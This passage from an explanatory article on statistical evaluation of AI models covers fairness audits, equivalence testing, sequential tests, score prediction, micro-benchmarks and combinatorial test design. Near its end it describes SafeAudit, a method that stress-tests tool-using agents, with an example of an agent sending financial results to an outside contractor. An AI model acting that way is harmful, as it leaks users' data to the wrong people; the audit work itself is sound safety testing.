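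To certify groups, the method bootstraps the largest error across all of them, much as described above. Estimates for tiny groups vary so much that they would set the threshold for every group, so Cherian and Candès weight each group's error by the group's size, then rescale so that reasonably large groups get margins close to the usual ones. The bounds hold for all groups at once, even for an infinite collection if its VC dimension is finite. In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès bounded the reliability of a prediction method over 1,275 overlapping ranges of its input.

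Cherian and Candès use Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to flag groups, reasoning that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. They prove that p-values from yes-or-no scores have the positive dependence the procedure requires, however the groups overlap, provided that the target is known in advance. They audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups defined by race, sex and age whose false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. With the false discovery rate held at 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

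These guarantees hold only as the sample size tends to infinity. In a hard simulation where every group was almost exactly at the limit, a certification procedure with a nominal error rate of 10% issued at least one false certificate in 14.5% of audits with 100 cases, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. Flagging was conservative on census data, where its actual false discovery rate was well below the nominal 10% at every sample size, because few acceptable groups are exactly at the limit.

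Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, keep the same definition of disparity but replace the bootstrap. Their method finds the most even set of weights on the observations that would make each group's disparity equal to a hypothesised value, such as zero. If the weights have to be very uneven, the data contradict that value. The test statistic follows a known distribution in large samples, so no resampling is needed.

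In their simulations with ten groups and 8,000 cases, intervals meant to cover the truth 95% of the time did so 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the bootstrap. A faster variant finished a set of simulations with 4,000 cases in about 2 seconds, while the bootstrap took 50 minutes. With ten groups and 2,000 cases, however, the variant's intervals covered the truth only 91.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the bootstrap. The comparison used the simpler of Cherian and Candès's two bootstrap procedures, which omits the rescaling they recommend.

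A certificate also has a different meaning in each method. Cherian and Candès certify a group when the data show that its disparity is within a stated tolerance, whereas Tang and colleagues certify a model when the data fail to show that any disparity differs from zero. An auditor with very few cases will seldom detect a disparity, so Tang and colleagues' test will usually certify the model even if it is unfair. Their guarantee for flagging also requires groups that do not overlap, so it does not cover an audit of "women", "people under 25" and "women under 25" together.

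### What certification costs when comparing models

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studies the same confusion in claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. Developers compress models, for example by storing their weights less precisely, to make them cheaper to run. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. Two models can also have the same accuracy but get different items right. Of 1,707 public comparisons, 145 showed exactly equal accuracy, and the models differed in this way in 128 of those.

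Singh's remedy is to choose a margin, such as 2 points, and run two tests at 5% each. One must show that the compressed model is not worse by 2 points or more, and the other that it is not better by 2 points or more. This is an intersection-union test with two parts, so neither part needs a correction. The number of items depends on how often the two models disagree on an item, because items where both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy:

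n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (share of items with disagreement) / (margin)².

This number of items gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. Singh presents it as giving an 80% chance of certification, but certification requires both tests to pass. Since the tests cannot both fail at once, both pass 60% of the time. For an 80% chance that both pass, each must pass 90% of the time, which raises the normal quantile from 0.842 to 1.282 and the number of items by 39%.

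| Benchmark | Typical disagreement | Singh's count for a 2-point margin | Count for an 80% chance of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons pooled | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

All these counts assume that the two models are equally accurate, and any real difference raises them. They also cover only one comparison. If a developer tested an equally accurate compressed model on ten independent benchmarks, with an 80% chance of certification on each, the model would be certified on all ten about 11% of the time.

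Claims that one model is better than another need corrections for the opposite reason, because when a table compares many pairs, some differences can appear by chance. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which makes 40 pairs. In 11 of them, the benchmark had too few items to give an evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one.

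Bonferroni's correction for 40 comparisons raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors. The required number of items grows by a factor of ((3.23 + 0.84)/(1.96 + 0.84))², or about 2.11, but the number of unresolved pairs rises only from 11 to 14 because most pairs were far from the boundary. All seven pairs with gaps of 2 points or less were already unresolved, and 22 of the 23 pairs with gaps above 5 points stayed resolved after the correction. One model in an unresolved pair may still be better than the other, but the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

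### Correlated items and effective sample size

Correlation between properties can reduce the number of items needed, but correlation between items increases it. Suppose the company's 10,000 prompts come from 1,000 conversations, with 10 prompts from each, and let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same conversation. The variance of the measured rate is then larger than for independent items by a factor of

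1 + (10 − 1)ρ.

For ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the effective sample size is 10,000/1.9, or about 5,260, and every margin is about 38% wider. At ρ = 1, each conversation would count as a single item. Miller's result for DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, implies a correlation of about 0.5.

The effective sample size differs between properties. An assistant that answers in the wrong language will probably do so throughout a conversation, while wrong dates may be scattered almost at random. A suite of 10,000 prompts may therefore be equivalent to about 1,000 independent items for measuring wrong-language answers and nearly 10,000 for measuring wrong dates. The bootstrap can account for these differences if the company resamples whole conversations instead of single answers.

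Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro into its 14 subjects, which average 859 items each. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was only 0.036, but it multiplied the variance by 31.5 and raised the required number of items from 432 to 13,621. Of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, the number unresolved rose from four to six. Other ways of grouping the items left between five and nine pairs unresolved. The adjustment is appropriate if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of subjects. If the claim concerns only those 14, in fixed proportions, the adjustment is too severe because the choice of subjects adds no chance variation.

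### Stopping early

Testing costs money, so the company may prefer to check its results as they come in and stop once they are clear, but this raises the false-positive rate of an ordinary test. A test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of about 14% if the company checks it at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, and about 19% with ten checks. Tests that require a run of clean answers have the same problem. If the company restarts its count after each failure, it will eventually get 299 clean answers in a row however high the true failure rate is, unless every answer fails.

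Sequential methods remain valid even if results are checked continuously, and many are easiest to understand as betting. To test whether the false-citation rate is 1% or more, the company starts with an imaginary £1. Before each answer, it bets that the answer will contain no false citations, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. If the rate is 1% or more, the company cannot expect to make money, and the chance that its capital ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. It can therefore stop as soon as it has £20 and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. This running capital is an example of an e-process.

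If the company bets everything each time, a clean answer multiplies its capital by 1/0.99 and a failure reduces it to zero. It reaches £20 after 299 clean answers, as in the fixed-size test. If it bets about half its capital each time, it needs 601 clean answers, but a failure adds only about 137 to that number. Betting half therefore lets testing continue after a failure without invalidating the result.

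*CELEUS* (2026) uses this construction to produce a confidence interval that an evaluator can check after every item. A candidate score stays in the interval until the bets against it have won enough. The method also saves labels by choosing informative items to evaluate, predicting scores for the rest, and correcting for prediction errors. In the experiments, it reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than competing methods. But a threshold that stays valid under continuous checking requires more items than a single test at the end. Kotawala found that it required 2.15 times as many on MMLU-Pro. One gap of 1.88 points had an ordinary p-value of 0.00006 but did not meet this stricter threshold.

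The guarantee in *CELEUS* covers one score at all times. If the company runs 100 such intervals, each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong at some moment, so up to five could be wrong on average. Stopping the whole run at a permitted moment keeps each interval valid by itself, but does not make the 100 valid together. The danger is greatest if the company stops when any one property looks bad and reports that property. Conversely, a Bonferroni correction to ordinary tests at the end of the run covers all 100 properties at that moment, but not the results the company saw earlier.

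If a dashboard shows every property at every moment, the company needs to guard against both sources of error. It can do so by dividing the 5% equally among the 100 sequential tests, so that each must reach £2,000 instead of £20. If the company bets everything each time, each property needs 757 clean answers, the same number as in the fixed-size test with Bonferroni's correction.

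## Predicting many scores from a few benchmarks

All the methods so far require the company to score every property it reports on. But a model that does well on graduate-level science questions usually does well on mathematics and programming too, so someone who knows a few of its scores can guess many others. If the same were true of all 100 properties, the company could measure five of them and calculate the rest.

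The strongest support for this idea comes from rankings of models. Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025), in *SimBA*, ranked language models by how often each one beat the others. Win rates from one of the 16 datasets in HELM, a broad suite for language models, had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those from the whole suite. The same was true of one of the 58 datasets in MMLU. Two or three randomly chosen datasets usually did as well, so careful selection hardly mattered. BigBenchLite's 74 datasets are more varied, and it took 21 of them to reach the same correlation. In 62% of its pairs of datasets, each dataset's scores explained less than half of the variation in the other's. Subramani and colleagues call their correlation "coverage", but it describes the order of the models and gives no margin of error for any model's score.

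### How two numbers can produce a whole scorecard

Predicting the scores themselves requires a statistical model of how they are related. Suppose every AI model has two numbers, one for general ability and one for how far it leans towards coding rather than mathematics. Every benchmark has a weight for each number, and an AI model's score is the sum of each number times its weight. Model A below has the numbers 8 and 1, and the mathematics benchmark has the weights 8 and −4, so model A scores 8 × 8 + 1 × (−4) = 60 in mathematics.

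| Model (its two numbers) | Mathematics (weights 8, −4) | Coding (weights 8, 4) | Science (weights 10, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 1) | 60 | 68 | 82 |
| B (6, 2) | 40 | 56 | 64 |
| C (7, −2) | 64 | 48 | 66 |
| D (unknown) | 52 | 60 | ? |

Model D is new and has not taken the science test. If its numbers are g and d, its other scores give the equations 8g − 4d = 52 and 8g + 4d = 60, so g = 7 and d = 1. The science weights come from the earlier models A and B, whose numbers are already known. Solving the equations for their science scores of 82 and 64 gives weights of 10 and 2. D's predicted science score is therefore 10 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 72.

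A table with this structure has rank 2. Even if it had a hundred more columns, D's two known scores would be enough to fill in its row. Real scores fit the pattern only approximately, so a predictor needs more than two scores per model and uses the numbers and weights that give the smallest errors.

### The evidence from 84 models

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) of Microsoft Research looked for this structure in public scores. They collected results from release posts, system cards, technical reports and leaderboards up to May 2026, then merged near-duplicates and dropped models and benchmarks with few results. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 known scores filling 23.3% of the table.

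They give two reasons for treating the table as rank 2. First, when they hid some known scores and predicted them from the rest, two factors gave the lowest error. With scores in the form their predictor uses, this was also true when they held out the newest 17 models as a block. Second, in parts of the table with no gaps, two factors explained 91% to 98% of the variation among models. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the complete parts are small. The one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways.

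The first factor tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from web-search and competition-mathematics tests.

Their predictor, BenchPress, first converts each percentage score s to ln(s/(100 − s)). On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than a rise from 50% to 90%. BenchPress then rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread. The predicted score is the benchmark's average, adjusted for the model's own average level, plus a two-factor correction like the one in the worked example. Each model therefore has three numbers, one for its average level and one for each factor.

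BenchPress finds the factors by starting with random values and alternating between two steps. It fits each model's numbers to that model's known scores while holding the benchmark weights fixed, then fits the weights while holding the models' numbers fixed. A penalty on large values prevents a model with few known scores from getting extreme numbers. BenchPress averages ten such runs and converts the result back to the original scale.

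| What the predictor knew about each model | Scores counted | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| A random half of its known scores | Hidden scores only | 4.6 points |
| Five benchmarks chosen to predict the rest | All scores, with known ones at zero error | 3.93 points |
| Five low-cost benchmarks chosen in the same way | All scores, with known ones at zero error | 4.55 points |
| Five random scores, for 27 newer models | All scores, with known ones at zero error | 4.83 points |
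| Ten random scores, for the same 27 models | All scores, with known ones at zero error | 2.57 points |

For comparison, predicting that every model will get the benchmark's average score gives a median error of about 10 points. The five best predictors were GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (both expert-level questions), MMLU-Pro, Codeforces (a programming contest rating), and ARC-AGI-1 (a puzzle test). Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose these five using the same table on which they measured the error, so they warn that 3.93 points is not an estimate of how well the five would work on new models.

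The test on newer models is a fairer guide to what the company could expect. It covers 27 models released from January to November 2025, and for each one the predictor learned only from models released earlier. However, the reported medians include the known scores as zero errors, which makes the results look better, especially with ten known scores. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table. With ten of them counted as zero errors, its reported median of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of its 11 real errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, and its median error with ten known was 5.7 points.

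Some of the prediction error comes from the scores themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs and by more than 5 points between testing programs. Scores on small benchmarks vary even more. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so if a model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly, its score in a single run has a standard error of 9 points, and no predictor could match such a score closely every time.

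The result also holds on other data. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error on hidden scores was 4.43 points. On a separate table built from HELM it was 2.87 points, although guessing each benchmark's median score gave an error of only 4.12 points. When two models differed by at least 5 points on a benchmark, BenchPress's predictions put them in the right order 92% of the time.

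### When its authors distrust a prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 factors that might affect the prediction error. Predictions were worse for benchmarks with widely varying scores, few known scores or no other benchmark closely correlated with them. They were also worse for weaker models, models that do not reason step by step before answering, and models with few known scores or no similar model in the table. Training the predictor only on old models made it worse at predicting new models' scores. Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category, such as the other mathematics tests when predicting a mathematics score, made no detectable difference.

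They combined several of these signs with how much different predictors disagreed to estimate how reliable each prediction was. For the most reliable fifth of predictions, the median error was 1.83 points. But the intervals that should contain 90% of the true scores were about 27 points wide, so a typical prediction of 60% comes with a range of about 46% to 74%.

### Choosing items within a benchmark

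An evaluator can also run a few items from a benchmark and use the results to predict the score on the full benchmark. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes two influential methods for doing this, both from 2024.

Anchor Points looks at how confident earlier models were on each item. If confidence on two items rises and falls together from model to model, the items carry much the same information. The method groups such items and keeps the one at the centre of each group. The other method, tinyBenchmarks, uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. In a common version of the theory, a model with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

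1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model 2 units above it has an 88% chance. tinyBenchmarks estimates such values from earlier models' results, groups similar items and keeps the item nearest the centre of each group.

These methods need a lot of earlier results. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) report in *EffiEval* that such methods have used data from 400 to 5,000 models on a single dataset. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had only 18 models in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, and the item groupings were unstable. When they refitted the item values on different subsets of those models, the correlation between the resulting patterns of similarity was as low as 0.30 on one benchmark and never above 0.92.

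Yauney and colleagues asked how far apart two models' accuracies must be for a small subset of items to rank them correctly. They measured the smallest accuracy gap on the full benchmark at which the subset ranks two models the same way as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. They computed this gap for several item-selection methods and for random selection, using results from up to 470 models.

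With 10 items, no method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, or 4 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no set of 10 items gave the right order more than 65% of the time. With 500 items, several methods, including random choice, gave the right order more than 90% of the time. Distinguishing models with similar scores often took about 250 items, and random choice was already competitive at that size. With 25 items, 51% of comparisons among instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters were unreliable. Each of the 25 items is worth 4 points, so a smaller gap cannot appear in the scores.

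Selection is therefore most useful when the budget is very small and the models differ greatly. Ten items chosen with Anchor Points could rank models more than 4 points apart on MMLU-Pro, which helps to discard weak candidates early in development.

Most of these comparisons measure how well a subset agrees with the benchmark its items came from. Yauney and colleagues also split each benchmark in half, chose items from one half, and treated the other as a fresh draw of questions. This is closer to the company's problem, which concerns future prompts. Even a subset that reproduced the first half's scores perfectly would still have that half's chance error. On GPQA, which has 448 questions, the standard error of one model's score on half the benchmark can be as high as 3.3 points.

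Choosing items at random also makes the error predictable. If a model scores 80% on a full benchmark, its score on 100 random items should differ from that by about 3.2 points on average. On four benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found average errors of 2.9 to 3.6 points for 100 random items, and 2.1 to 6.8 points for the published tinyBenchmarks subsets. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the tinyBenchmarks subset estimated scores more accurately than random items did but ranked models less accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.895 rather than 0.953.

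The company can also use a random sample to estimate any property it names in advance, whereas a selected subset is designed to estimate one score. A subset chosen to predict accuracy on a benchmark may include hardly any prompts that tempt an assistant to invent a citation, and Hoeffding's bound does not apply to it because its items were not drawn at random.

### Errors that cancel in the total

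A subset can also estimate the overall score correctly while getting the individual capabilities wrong. Suppose an assistant's true scores on five capabilities are 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the estimates from a small subset are 60, 90, 50, 70 and 30. Both sets average 60, so the overall estimate is exact, but the estimate for every capability is off by at least 10 points.

Yao and colleagues warn about this and have measured a milder form of it. They tested 18 models on about 61,500 prompts from 35 benchmarks, which they sorted into five capabilities (agentic tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics). They used 13 selection methods and random choice to pick subsets of 70 to 200 prompts. For each subset, they calculated the average error in the overall score and the average error in the five capability scores, both as a percentage of the true score.

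| Method, with 200 prompts | Error in overall score | Average error per capability |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity method with the best overall score | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| Facility location | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Random choice | 7.9% | 17.4% |

The method in the first row had the lowest overall error, but it was no better than random choice at estimating individual capabilities. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would have chosen it. Facility location, the method Yao and colleagues recommend, picks prompts so that every prompt in the full suite has a close match in the subset, judging closeness from the text alone. It needs no earlier results and did well on both measures. Even so, an error of 11.3% would turn a true capability score of 60 into about 53 or 67. The 200 prompts are spread over 35 benchmarks, an average of fewer than six each.

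The same problem applies to the company's 100 properties. If the company combined them into one failure score, a subset that overstated needless refusals and understated missing dose warnings could still get the combined score right. An accurate total would not help customers who relied on the dose warnings.

### Overlap among tests for physical AI

Tests in one narrow field might overlap more than tests that range from mathematics to web search. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) examined this in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* for models that reason about space and objects, as a robot must. They collected results for 51 models on 12 benchmarks and ran 159 missing evaluations themselves.

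All the correlations between benchmarks were positive, but the average rank correlation was only 0.487. Two pairs were nearly interchangeable, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. When Navasardyan and Davtyan predicted each benchmark's scores from the other 11, they explained 32% to 73% of the variation among models. One common factor accounted for 55% of the variation in the whole table of scores, and it closely followed the models' general ability on tests unrelated to robotics.

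They note that a benchmark can be hard to predict because it measures something distinct or because its scores are noisy. RealWorldQA, the least predictable benchmark, has 765 items, enough to keep noise from the choice of items below 4% of the variation among models, so this noise explains little of the unpredictability. Differences in how developers ran the tests and the small number of models from which to learn the relationships could still contribute.

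Overlap also affects rankings. Two of the 12 benchmarks test the ability to point to a location, so an average of all 12 counts that ability twice. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each pair of substitutes into one score, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places. GPT-4o rose nine places and MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine.

Their smallest recommended suite has four benchmarks and keeps 78.5% of the "utility" of all 12. A benchmark has high utility when its scores vary widely across models and the benchmarks already chosen do not predict them. Utility is therefore a sensible guide for building a leaderboard, but it does not bound the error in predicting the eight omitted scores.

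### From capability scores to a list of properties

The company's first difficulty is that a median error does not limit the error on the worst-predicted property. If the median is 4 points, half of the errors are larger, and the largest could be 40. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also provide intervals, but these are about 27 points wide even without a guarantee that they all hold simultaneously. Such wide intervals do not help the company decide whether a failure rate is below 1%.

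The intervals also depend on the new model resembling the models in the table. In the earlier sections, the company drew prompts at random and could make a claim about any assistant, however unusual. Here the claim about a new model is inferred from past models, which were not drawn at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that their method cannot reliably predict scores for a model with no close neighbour in the table, and that the two-factor structure describes the current data and may not last.

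Conduct may be especially hard to predict from a few benchmarks because developers can change it deliberately. Suppose a developer trains its assistant to refuse fewer harmless requests. The refusal rate could fall by half while the mathematics and coding scores stay the same. A predictor that uses only those scores would predict the same refusal rate before and after the change.

This method cannot predict a property that nobody has measured on any model. In the worked example, the science weights came from earlier models' science scores. Without those scores, we would have no equations to solve for the weights and could not use D's two scores to predict its science score. More generally, two models can have the same measured scores but differ on unmeasured ones.

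The company could score the property on a few of its earlier assistants, but correlations across so few models can be misleading. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web research. Only five models had scores on both, all among the strongest available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the correlation to this small, uniform group and warn against treating it as a real relationship.

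There is only thin evidence on whether safety scores follow the same pattern as capability scores. The table of 133 benchmarks has one safety column, which combines a suite of tests into a single score. Of the 132 benchmarks with enough data, it was the hardest to predict from any single other benchmark. Its best predictor was HumanEval, a coding test, with a correlation of 0.62, whereas the median benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its best predictor. It was also among the five benchmarks most weakly related to the general capability factor. One composite score cannot show how scores for separate kinds of conduct would vary, but it gives the company no reason to expect capability scores to predict them.

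The table has a few other scores related to conduct. Two hallucination rates had a correlation of 0.997, but they come from two versions of the same test. A benchmark of how often a model clearly pushes back appeared in both of the ten-benchmark sets that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose from low-cost tests to minimise error. Their procedure may have picked it because it helps to predict other scores, or because other scores predict it poorly and measuring it removes its error from the total.

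Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that even when other benchmarks predict a benchmark's score, running it can show where a model fails, whether the model may have seen the test data before and how it handles new kinds of data. They see predictions mainly as a way to decide which evaluations are worth running, particularly during development, when engineers test many versions of a model. An engineer choosing between two training runs can tolerate an error of 5 points in most scores. Before release, the company can compare predicted scores with measured ones to look for surprises. If the predicted score is 72% and the measured score is 50%, the new model differs from the earlier ones in some way, and the company will learn this only by running the test.

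## Covering a described input space by enumeration

Software testers also choose fixed suites by listing the factors that vary between situations, giving each factor a few possible values, and writing tests until every relevant combination of values has occurred. This method needs neither a random draw nor scores from earlier models. The company might list ten yes-or-no factors for its assistant, such as whether web search is on, whether the user writes in a language other than English, and whether the user has attached a file. Some faults appear only when two factors take particular values together. For example, the assistant might invent citations when search is on and the user writes in Finnish, but cite sources correctly when search is off or the user writes in English.

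### Six tests for ten factors

Ten yes-or-no factors have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. The company could test them all, but thirty factors would have more than a billion, so testers settle for covering smaller combinations. Any two factors have four combinations of values, and ten factors form 45 pairs, which makes 180 pairs of values to cover. A single test contains 45 of them, one for each pair of factors. Six tests are enough for all 180:

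| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is a factor, and 1 means yes. Test A sets every factor to 0, so it covers 0 and 0 for every pair. In the other five tests, each factor is 1 exactly three times, and no two factors are 1 in the same three tests. Any two factors must therefore both be 1 in at least one of these five tests, which covers 1 and 1. Because their sets of three differ, each factor is also 1 in some test where the other is 0, which covers the two remaining combinations. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so this design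 can handle up to ten factors.

A table like this is a covering array. Its strength, t, is the size of the combinations it covers, so this one has strength 2.

### Why the number of tests grows slowly, then fast

The same construction works for longer arrays. With eight tests there are 35 ways to choose four of the last seven, so eight tests cover every pair among 35 factors. Ten tests are enough for 126 factors and twelve for 462. Adding two tests multiplies the possible number of factors by about 3.6, so the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman give logarithmic growth as the general rule for any fixed strength and number of values.

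Covering larger combinations takes many more tests. If each factor has v values, any t factors have v^t combinations of values, and each test can contain only one of these, so the array needs at least v^t tests. With four values per factor, the minimum is 16 tests for pairs, 64 for triples and 4,096 for combinations of six. For five two-valued factors, Ministry of Testing's *Software Testers Unite* shows an array of 6 tests that covers all pairs and one of 11 tests that covers all triples. Testing every combination of all five factors would take 32 tests.

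The size of the combinations a suite needs to cover depends on how many values it takes to trigger a failure. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, in LogiGear Magazine, reports that a single value, such as a file name over a certain length, caused about 40% of a web server's failures. Two values together caused another 30%, and combinations of three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. No fault in any of the programs studied required a combination of seven values. A pairwise array would therefore have triggered about 70% of the web server's failures if the testers had listed the right factors and values. Testers long stopped at pairs because algorithms for larger combinations were too slow, but Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe newer algorithms that make larger combinations practical to test. All these failures occurred in conventional software, and failures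 of language models may depend on more factors at once.

The company can also check a suite it already has. A report from NIST describes how to measure the share of possible combinations that any set of tests contains. Lanus and Freeman illustrate this with four animals described by three two-valued features (hair, live birth and habitat). The four animals contain 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values. The missing pairs are hair without live birth and an ocean habitat without live birth. The company could tag each of its 10,000 prompts with its values for the ten factors, find which of the 180 pairs are missing, and write prompts for those.

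Some evidence suggests that such gaps matter for learned models. Lanus and Freeman report that a model trained to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, while a model trained on northern images did no worse on southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. These gaps were in the training data, but a test suite needs the missing combinations to reveal the weakness.

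### How many random tests reach a list of objectives

Testers sometimes cannot construct a test for each item on a list. For example, a programmer may want to run every line of a program at least once but not know which inputs reach which lines, or whether some lines can run at all. The usual approach is to try random inputs until they stop reaching new lines. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calculates in advance how many inputs this takes.

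Suppose there are k objectives, such as lines of code. Each is reached by every test, by no test or by some tests, so there are 3^k possible patterns. If a pattern is wrong for more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that n random tests all fit it is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than exp(−εn). By the union bound, the chance that any such pattern survives is at most 3^k exp(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

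n ≥ (k ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Walkinshaw and colleagues apply the formula to a program that classifies triangles and has 16 blocks of code. Setting ε and δ both to 10% gives 199 tests. After those tests, there is at least a 90% probability that no more than 10% of further tests would reach a block that none of the 199 had reached.

The number of tests grows in proportion to k, whereas the number needed to measure the rates of k properties grows only with ln k. This is because the guarantee concerns the chance of reaching any new objective, and the small chances of many rare objectives can add up. If 1,000 unreached objectives each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of turning up, and never turn up together, the next test has a 1 in 5 chance of reaching a new one. If the company treated its 180 pairs of values as objectives and set ε and δ to 5%, it would need 4,015 random prompts.

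The bound assumes that every test comes from the same fixed distribution, so testers can't use earlier results to choose later tests. It holds for any such distribution, which makes it weak on rare objectives. If the three sides of the triangle are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, one input in 100 is equilateral, and 199 tests have a 14% chance of missing the line of code that handles equilateral triangles. With sides from 1 to 100, that chance is 98%. The bound is 199 in both cases, because a line that only one input in 10,000 reaches hardly affects the share of future tests that find something new.

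The bound held up well in experiments. Walkinshaw and colleagues generated random tests for 7,198 Java classes and then doubled the number of tests. In 99.7% of the classes where generation succeeded, the median gain in code coverage was at most 10 percentage points. They also planted artificial faults, and in 99.6% of classes the doubled set caught less than 10 percentage points more of these. In a driving simulator, samples of the calculated size reached almost the same code as all 2,400 available drives. But for one control file, both the samples and the full set reached only 9% of the statements, so more drives of the same kind would have been pointless even though most of the file was untested.

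### Counting neurons instead of lines of code

Line coverage is of little use for testing a language model, because the model performs nearly the same calculations for every prompt, with different numbers. Researchers have therefore measured coverage of neurons, the individual values that a network computes. The simplest criterion, which the DeepXplore testing system introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold. Finer criteria divide each neuron's usual range into intervals and count how many the tests reach, or count the neurons that leave the range seen in training. Others measure how neurons within a layer vary together, or how neurons in one layer affect those in the next.

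Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested in *Antidote or Placebo?* whether such criteria provide useful information about a test suite for language models. They stated two orderings that a good criterion should produce. In the first, a suite of varied texts scores above a larger suite of slight variations on a few texts, which scores above a smaller suite of the same kind. In the second, a suite drawn from two categories scores above an equally large suite drawn from one, which scores above a suite half the size from that same category.

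On classification tasks, the first ordering held in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type, and the second in 30 of 33. On text generation, the first held in 18 of 22. With a low threshold, the simplest criterion gave 100% for the BERT model on the varied suite and both repetitive ones, so a perfect score did not show that a suite was varied. The score for the criterion based on how neurons vary together can fall when tests are added, and the score for a modified version depends on the order in which they are added.

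The criteria were much less useful for identifying tests that expose errors. Ren and colleagues altered texts slightly, and some of the altered versions made the model change a correct answer while others did not. Adding either kind to a suite raised coverage by nearly the same amount. For models that only generate text, the share of neurons leaving their training range rose by 22.1 points with the error-causing versions and 21.6 with the harmless ones. The average difference across all criteria was about 0.3 points. Using three criteria together to guide the search for new tests raised the number of error-causing texts from 1,589 to 2,045 in 10,000, while using the simplest criterion alone raised it only to 1,604. The models had at most a few billion parameters and are now old, but the results give no reason to treat high neuron coverage as evidence that a suite would find a model's errors.

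### An audit of tool-use benchmarks

A language model can also write the list of situations. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that act through tools such as email and payments. Their method, SafeAudit, gives a language model descriptions of the available tools and prompts it for 25 patterns, each a chain of tool calls with a point where something could go wrong. In one example, a user asks the agent to send financial results to the head of billing, the contact search returns both an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent picks the first match. The language model then turns each pattern into 20 concrete cases that vary the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent.

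To find out which of these 500 cases went beyond an existing benchmark, Chen and colleagues turned the benchmark into rules. A language model wrote a "MUST" or "MUST NOT" rule for each benchmark case, and they reduced these to a short set, between 7 and 20 rules for one of the agents, that prevented all the benchmark's failures. They added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, reran the generated cases that were still unsafe, and dropped any that a judge model now marked safe. The uncovered rate is the share of generated cases still unsafe after the last rule. Each range below covers four environments, such as email or travel:

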